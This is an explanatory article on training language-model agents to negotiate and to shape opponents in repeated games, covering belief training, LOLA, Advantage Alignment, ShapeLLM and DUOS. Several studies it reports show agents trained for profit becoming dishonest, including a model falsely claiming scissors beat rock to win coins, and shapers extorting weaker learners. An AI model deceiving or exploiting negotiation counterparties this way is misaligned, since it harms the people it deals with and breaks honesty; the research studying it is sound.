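action objective = expected sum of (payoff + α × entropy)

Entropy measures how varied the agent's choices are, and α sets the weight of the entropy bonus, which keeps the agent from settling on a few actions while its beliefs are still poor. Training switches between the two rewards every ten updates, for about 120 updates in total. Each result is measured against the average for the same role, so a seller doesn't get credit just because sellers usually do better.

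#### Does training the beliefs help?

The researchers tested EpiAgent in price bargaining and a small poker game with three cards. Each player received a hidden persona, such as patient or urgent in bargaining and aggressive or conservative in poker. The table shows average rewards against five kinds of agent. In bargaining, a reward of 0 means the player got its worst acceptable price, and 1 means it got its target price.

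| Agent | Bargaining, as seller | Poker, moving first |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on payoff, no stated beliefs | 0.248 | 0.040 |
| Stated beliefs, but only actions trained | 0.204 | 0.031 |
| EpiAgent | 0.321 | 0.091 |

Stating beliefs didn't help until training also rewarded their accuracy. EpiAgent achieved this although it spent only about half its updates on choosing actions.

The agent also got better at identifying its opponent's persona. To test whether it used its beliefs about the persona, the researchers had it play against an untrained agent and replaced those beliefs with either a random persona or the true one.

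| Belief | Buyer | Seller | Poker, moving second | Poker, moving first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.009 | 0.406 | 0.049 | 0.091 |
| EpiAgent's own | 0.160 | 0.429 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| True | 0.197 | 0.506 | 0.232 | 0.195 |

Using its own beliefs, the buyer got about 80% of the benefit of knowing the true persona, while the seller got less than a quarter. The buyer's gain over random beliefs was far larger than the reported standard deviation of its rewards, but the seller's was not.

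The poker results also depend heavily on the training schedule. Against the untrained agent, EpiAgent scored 0.18 when training switched every ten updates, but only 0.04 when it switched every five or fifteen. The agent trained on payoff alone scored 0.11 against the same opponent. The researchers chose the ten-update schedule by testing against the untrained agent, which is also one of the five opponents in the main results.

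Most of the test opponents were absent from training, but all used the same base model and personas. This matters because the belief reward relies on the model's own assumptions about how a patient or urgent player behaves, which should be fairly accurate for a copy of itself but may be wrong for a person or another model. EpiAgent's accuracy at naming personas partly tests its forecasts, but the study doesn't report how well the agent predicted opponents' moves.

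### What training for profit does to honesty

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studies how rewarding profit changes what agents claim and believe. In each round, a buyer and seller name prices and send messages simultaneously. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's price, they trade at the midpoint. GPT-5.2, which sees both sides' true limits, rates honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest), and credulity from 0 (very distrustful) to 4 (fully trusting).

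Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were already misleading without this training. When they knew the other side's limit and the other side didn't know theirs, their honesty averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. But as in the car negotiations, knowing more about the opponent didn't produce tougher bargaining. The informed side got the worse deal. Uninformed Claude Opus 4.7 buyers took 69% of the surplus, and uninformed sellers took 64%. Tests on GPT-5.2 suggest that not knowing the other side's limit made the uninformed side bolder. It opened beyond that limit about two thirds of the time, while the informed side conceded more than usual.

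The researchers then used two learning algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, to train Qwen3-8B against an untrained copy of itself, rewarding it for its own share of the surplus. The price and honesty figures below are from negotiations in which only the trained agent knew both sides' limits. The credulity figures are from negotiations in which each side knew only its own limit.

| Change after training | Buyer, GRPO | Buyer, CISPO | Seller, GRPO | Seller, CISPO |
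|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price, as a share of the surplus | −0.45 | −0.46 | +0.35 | +0.47 |
| Trained agent's honesty | −0.35 | −0.36 | −0.44 | −0.72 |
| Trained agent's credulity | +0.11 | +0.12 | −0.40 | −0.65 |

After training, both buyers and sellers got better prices and became less honest, although the reward had no term for deception. Sellers became much less trusting, while buyers became slightly more trusting. The CISPO seller pushed the average price just above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average. But the seller's deal rate fell by 28 percentage points, which offset some of its gain.

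Without messages, the trained buyer's price advantage almost disappeared. The trained seller kept its price advantage, but in one condition its deal rate fell from 63% to 2.5%.

Training one model in both roles through self-play didn't lead to an even split between the two sides. When only the buyer knew both limits, the CISPO model's seller gained 0.15 of the surplus and its buyer lost 0.22. Total surplus fell from 0.90 to 0.83 because more negotiations failed.

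The honesty scores may partly reflect tougher pricing. In one example, the model's messages were almost the same before and after self-play training, but its offers became much more aggressive. An untrained buyer's credulity score rose by 0.46 when the buyer faced the GRPO seller, so the score depends on the conversation as well as the agent. A second judge model, GLM 5.2, ranked the experiments in almost the same order but gave different absolute scores. The price effects held for goods costing up to $10,000, but the training covered only one small model with its reasoning switched off.

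### Choosing opponents, rewards and tests

Few of these studies can show that training improved the agent's reading of its opponent.

| Study | Trained against | Unseen opponents in tests | Forecasts scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* | One seller model | GPT-5.4 and three hostile personas | No |
| Bergemann and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | o3-mini | No |
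| Wang, Duan and colleagues | Itself | Models from other training methods, and seven new games | No |
| *EpiAgent* | Itself, with personas | Other agents on the same base model | Personas only |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | An untrained copy, or itself | None | No |

A trainer should start with opponents that call for different responses and reveal their type through play. As in the example with soft and tough sellers, the rarer type has to appear often enough for adapting to improve the agent's results. Other language models, simple programs and earlier versions of the agent would add variety, and the trainer can favour those the agent beats about half the time.

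The reward for payoff should include a penalty for deals that are worse than no deal. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate*, which used a full-point penalty for breaking the budget, the rate of offers above the budget fell from 10% to 0.1%. The trainer also knows the agent's true limit, so a program could penalise explicit lies such as "I can't go below £80". Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite earlier work by Liao and colleagues that used a falsehood detector in this way. Misleading hints are harder to catch than explicit lies.

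Forecasts need their own reward, preferably one that scores the probabilities the agent assigns. If an opponent rejects an offer 60% of the time, an agent that forecasts 60% averages −0.67 under a logarithmic score, while an overconfident agent that forecasts 90% averages −0.98. If the reward were one point for naming the right outcome, both agents would predict "reject" and score the same. The forecast score shouldn't influence the agent's moves, because logarithmic scores are never positive, and an agent rewarded for their sum over a conversation could improve its total by ending the conversation early.

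For the final test, the trainer should hold out whole types of opponent, including some that run on a different base model, and measure payoff, forecasts and honesty separately. Replacing the agent's beliefs with true ones and then with random ones, as in the EpiAgent study, shows whether the beliefs affect its play. Changing one thing at a time also helps. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) tests a trained seller on a mixed group of buyer models while widening the buyers' budgets and lifting a restriction on their first offers. This is a demanding test, but if the seller did badly, the trainer wouldn't know which change was responsible.

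The test should also match the conditions in which the agent will work. In the tournament reported in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), an agent that had trained only on isolated negotiations made far fewer deals once rival agents competed for the same customers. A version that had trained with rivals avoided this problem but failed because some of its inputs had different values in the tournament than in training.

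## Influencing an opponent that learns

An agent that predicts its opponent's next move perfectly can still play badly if its own moves change what the opponent does later. A simple example of such an opponent is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the agent's last move. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The table shows what four plans earn against tit-for-tat over ten rounds.

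| Agent's plan | Points per round | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 5, then 1 nine times | 14 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 5 and 0 in turn | 25 |
| Always cooperate | 3 ten times | 30 |
| Cooperate nine times, then defect | 3 nine times, then 5 | 32 |

As with social chain-of-thought, an agent that plays the best response to each predicted move will always defect, which earns only 14 points here. It also needs to forecast how its own move will change the opponent's later moves. Switching to permanent defection gains 2 points immediately but loses 2 in every later round, so it raises the agent's total only if the switch comes in the last round.

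Tit-for-tat reacts to the agent by a fixed rule, while an opponent that learns also changes its rule based on what has worked well for it. Opponent shaping means acting to steer that learning.

### Learning with opponent-learning awareness

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the opponent as a fixed part of the environment. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method, LOLA, in which the agent assumes that the opponent is about to take one ordinary learning step. It then tries to raise the payoff it will get after that step. The two updates are:

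ordinary: new θ₁ = θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁

LOLA: new θ₁ = θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ(∇₁∇₂V₂)

- θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that determine how the agent and the opponent play, such as the weights of a neural network.
- V₁ and V₂ are their expected total payoffs.
- δ is the size of the agent's learning step and η the size of the opponent's.
- ∇₁ and ∇₂ measure how a quantity changes with θ₁ and θ₂.

The extra term has the same structure as the one in FoPO. ∇₂V₁ measures how much a change in the opponent's play would help the agent, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's play changes what the opponent learns.

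Suppose the agent never cooperates after the opponent defects, and cooperates with probability r after the opponent cooperates. The opponent cooperates at random with probability c. With the payoffs above, their long-run averages per round are

V₁ = 1 + 4c − rc − rc²

V₂ = 1 + 4rc − c − rc²

If r and c are both 0.5, raising r changes the agent's payoff at a rate of −0.75, so an ordinary learner becomes less generous. But raising r also strengthens the opponent's incentive to cooperate, and more cooperation from the opponent raises the agent's payoff, each at a rate of 3. If η is 0.2, LOLA's extra term is 0.2 × 3 × 3 = 1.8. Adding this to −0.75 gives +1.05, so a LOLA agent becomes more generous. If η were below about 0.08, the opponent would learn too slowly for the agent's gain to offset its loss within one step.

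In experiments by Foerster and colleagues, pairs of ordinary learners mostly ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned to play tit-for-tat and cooperated.

LOLA needs the opponent's weights, or an estimate of them, and looks only one learning step ahead. It also assumes the opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. *COLA* (2022) calls this behavior "arrogant", because each agent assumes it can shape the other without being shaped itself.

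### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a simpler way to get a similar effect. They assume that the opponent learns to maximize its own payoff and usually chooses the actions it expects to pay best. The agent then learns in the ordinary way, but with a different measure of how good each move was:

A* = A₁ + βγ × S × A₂

A₁ and A₂ are again the agent's and the opponent's advantages, here for the same round. S is the sum of the agent's earlier advantages in the game, with recent rounds counting more. The discount γ makes later payoffs count less, and β sets the weight of the shaping term.

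Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1 for the opponent, and βγ is 0.5. If the game has gone well for the agent and S is 2, then A* is −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.5, and the agent learns to cooperate more in this situation. If the game has gone badly and S is −2, A* is −1.5 and the agent learns to cooperate less. Much like tit-for-tat, the agent helps opponents that have treated it well and punishes those that haven't. Duque and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, LOLA's update can be written in a similar form.

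In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues used the method to train Qwen2.5-7B. In one of their games, Trust-and-Split, two players repeatedly divide ten coins. Each player draws rock, paper or scissors in secret, and a coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. They exchange messages and then propose a split. Both do best in the long run if they tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more.

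The table shows average points per round. The greedy agents trained only on their own payoff, and the cooperators trained on the sum of both players' payoffs.

| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

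Advantage Alignment protected the agent from greedy opponents and still let it cooperate with agents like itself, but the agent also exploited cooperators somewhat. Ordinary training made every model tested greedy in all three games, including models that started out fairly cooperative.

The method isn't yet reliable. Two of the eight Qwen runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down. Training also requires the other player's payoffs, though the finished agent doesn't need them.

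### ShapeLLM

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026; first posted in October 2025) tested whether one language model can shape another without access to its weights or payoffs. Earlier shaping algorithms were a poor fit for language models. LOLA relies on second derivatives, which are noisy and take too much compute for large models. M-FOS needs two agents, one to play and one to adjust the player's strategy. SHAPER combines the two agents into one, but it stores what it learns about the opponent in a recurrent network's memory, which transformer-based language models lack.

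ShapeLLM puts this memory in the shaper's prompt. Before each move, the prompt includes the last round and a running count of outcomes, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3", where C is cooperation and D is defection. Each training trial has five consecutive episodes of 20 rounds, with five copies of the game running in parallel. The opponent is an ordinary learner that gets only the rules and the last round, and updates its weights after every episode. The shaper updates only at the end of the trial, to increase its total payoff over all five episodes. It can therefore learn to give up points early if this changes the opponent in a way that earns it more points later.

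Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and answered with a single token. After training, each pair played 100 more games. The table compares their average points per round with those of two ordinary learners.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
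| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Cooperative prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

#### The competitive games

The maximum score in this version of the prisoner's dilemma is 4, for defecting against a cooperator, and the shaper got almost that much. It first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally cut it again.

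This goes further than extortion, in which one player rewards the other just enough to make cooperating worthwhile. In the LOLA example, an agent with r = 0.6 is an extortioner. Its opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns the opponent 1.8 points a round and the agent 3.8. ShapeLLM's opponent, by contrast, could have raised its payoff from 0.10 to at least 1 by always defecting. It may no longer have tried defection often enough to find this out.

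In matching pennies, the game used in the hide-and-seek experiments, the shaper won nearly every round. In Chicken, each player can swerve or go straight, and both lose 5 points if neither swerves. Pairs of ordinary learners always settled on one player swerving, but which one varied between runs. The shaper went straight early in training and made the opponent swerve.

The shaper also succeeded against opponents that started with a 75%, 50% or 25% chance of cooperating, but the researchers trained a new shaper for each. They didn't test any shaper on a learner it hadn't trained against.

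To test whether the shaper won only because it had more information, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a count of the outcomes in the current episode. This made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In Chicken, the better-informed learner won, scoring 2.60 against 1.38. But it lost, scoring 1 against 3, when the opponent's actions had different labels, so the first result came from the models' initial tendencies.

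That control doesn't isolate the effect of shaping. The count restarted every episode, so the learner lacked the shaper's long memory as well as its long-term reward. The shaper also updated less often than its opponent, and in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken its learning rate was ten times lower. In Chicken, a player that goes straight and hardly changes will force a faster learner to swerve, even if the player takes no account of its opponent's learning. An ordinary learner that updates as slowly as the shaper would be a better control.

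#### The cooperative games

In the stag hunt, each player gets 4 points if both hunt stag. Hunting hare is safer but earns fewer points. Nine out of ten pairs of ordinary learners ended up hunting hare, while every pair with a shaper hunted stag. The shaper's self-interest was enough to produce cooperation here because the best outcome for it was also the best for its opponent.

In the cooperative prisoner's dilemma, the shaper received 6 points for mutual cooperation instead of 3, so it no longer gained by defecting on a cooperator. Its opponent's payoffs stayed the same, and both learned to cooperate. Under the ordinary payoffs, a shaper trained with the same method had exploited its opponent almost completely, so the shaper helped its opponent only when its own payoffs gave it a reason to.

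### Exploiting learners and cooperating with equals

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of whether shaping causes the opponent's cooperation. Its system, DUOS, learns its own learning rule. After each 20-round match, a small network takes the moves and the agent's own payoffs as input and adjusts how often the agent cooperates in each situation. The payoffs are 3, 5, 1 and 0, as in this section's opening example.

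At first, DUOS and an ordinary learner each cooperated about half the time. After 50 matches, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. In replays where DUOS used its final strategy from the first match onward, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its cooperation in the original games depended on how DUOS had changed over time.

Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 99.8% of their final rounds, and copies from separate training runs did about as well. However, when DUOS played itself in training, each copy received the average of both payoffs, which directly rewarded mutual cooperation. The result is therefore weak evidence that self-interested shapers will learn to cooperate. DUOS also failed to shape opponents in a more complex grid game, where its learned rule was almost the same as ordinary learning.

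LOLA agents learned to cooperate without a shared payoff. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) argue that this happens because an agent first learns to extort ordinary learners, which gives it an incentive not to defect all the time. When two such agents meet, each tries to make the other cooperate more, and they end up cooperating.

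#### Cooperation through inference

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) that the same process can start without any mechanism designed for shaping. They trained small recurrent networks on 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a random fixed strategy. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to infer it from the opponent's moves.

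The agents learned to cooperate with each other. To find out why, the researchers trained agents in stages:

1. An agent that trained against random fixed strategies learned to recognize its opponent and find the best response within a single game, without changing its weights.
2. The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that adapts to its opponent can be led into cooperating on unfair terms.
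3. Two extortioners then trained against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate, and training reinforced the change.

Two further tests support this account. Agents ended up defecting when the researchers told them whom they were facing, and when they trained only against other learners. In both cases, they had little reason to learn to adapt during a game, so their opponents had less to shape.

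The third stage was less stable with a second training algorithm. Agents trained with it moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later went back to defecting.

#### Who benefits

On the optimistic view, shaping makes cooperation stable because an agent that can reward and punish gives others a reason to treat it well. When Piche and colleagues froze an Advantage Alignment agent and trained a new agent to beat it, the new agent learned to cooperate with it instead.

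On the pessimistic view, the same skill lets stronger agents exploit weaker ones. An ordinary learner adapts to its opponent but doesn't consider how the opponent is adapting to it, and both ShapeLLM and DUOS won most of the available points against such learners. Cooperation is more likely when both sides can punish unfair treatment, so it is a poor safeguard for someone whose agent is much weaker than the other side's.

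An agent can also learn to exploit an opponent that doesn't learn. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B with low reasoning effort, and the smaller model's payoff rose as the larger one's fell. The smaller model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. As in the car sales of the previous section, training for profit had made an agent less honest. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result. This training exploits a fixed weakness rather than shaping the opponent, but it may be the more immediate risk for companies that use the same model for millions of conversations, because an attacker can practice against that model.

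### Agents that adapt only within a conversation

A deployed model's weights normally don't change during a conversation, so the results of ShapeLLM and DUOS don't apply directly. A negotiation may also give an opponent only ten rounds to learn from, while each update by ShapeLLM's opponent drew on 100 rounds and DUOS had 1,000 rounds in which to change its opponent.

The experiments of Weis and colleagues are closer to the case of language models, since their agents adapted within a game while their weights stayed fixed, and could still be extorted. But those agents were tiny networks trained on a single game. Language models can also adapt to what they read, though earlier sections described models that ignored useful evidence about their opponents. A model is hard to shape if it doesn't adapt, so making it better at adapting may also make it easier to extort.

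*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) tries to influence the opponent's beliefs instead of its weights, which is closer to how a deployed agent changes. The method improved behavior in some simple mixed-motive games, but its results in more complex games with hidden roles depended heavily on technical settings.

Deployed models also differ greatly in how often they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* tested 25 models on games that included a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Trying to teach GPT-5 Nano to cooperate would probably waste points, since it hardly ever cooperated in any round.

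Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds, in more than half of the rounds up to the ninth, and never in the tenth. This resembles the plan that earns 32 points against tit-for-tat. It suggests that the model takes future punishment into account, but a fixed script that defects in the last round would produce a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds, when its opponent could no longer punish it. An opponent that knew this could defect in the final round without having influenced how Claude plays.

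These habits can change between model versions, so a shaping strategy that works on one version may fail on the next. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3.

The effects of shaping could last longer if a developer trains a model on its past conversations, or if an agent keeps notes about earlier negotiations. A seller might concede in three small deals, leading the buyer's agent to record it as generous, and then use that reputation in a large deal.

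A tester could measure this by having a shaper play several games against a deployed model that keeps notes. In a second condition, the tester would erase the notes after each game. In a third, the shaper would use its final strategy from the start, as in the DUOS replay. If the shaper earns more in the first condition than in the other two, its earlier behavior has changed how the model plays in later games, through the notes.
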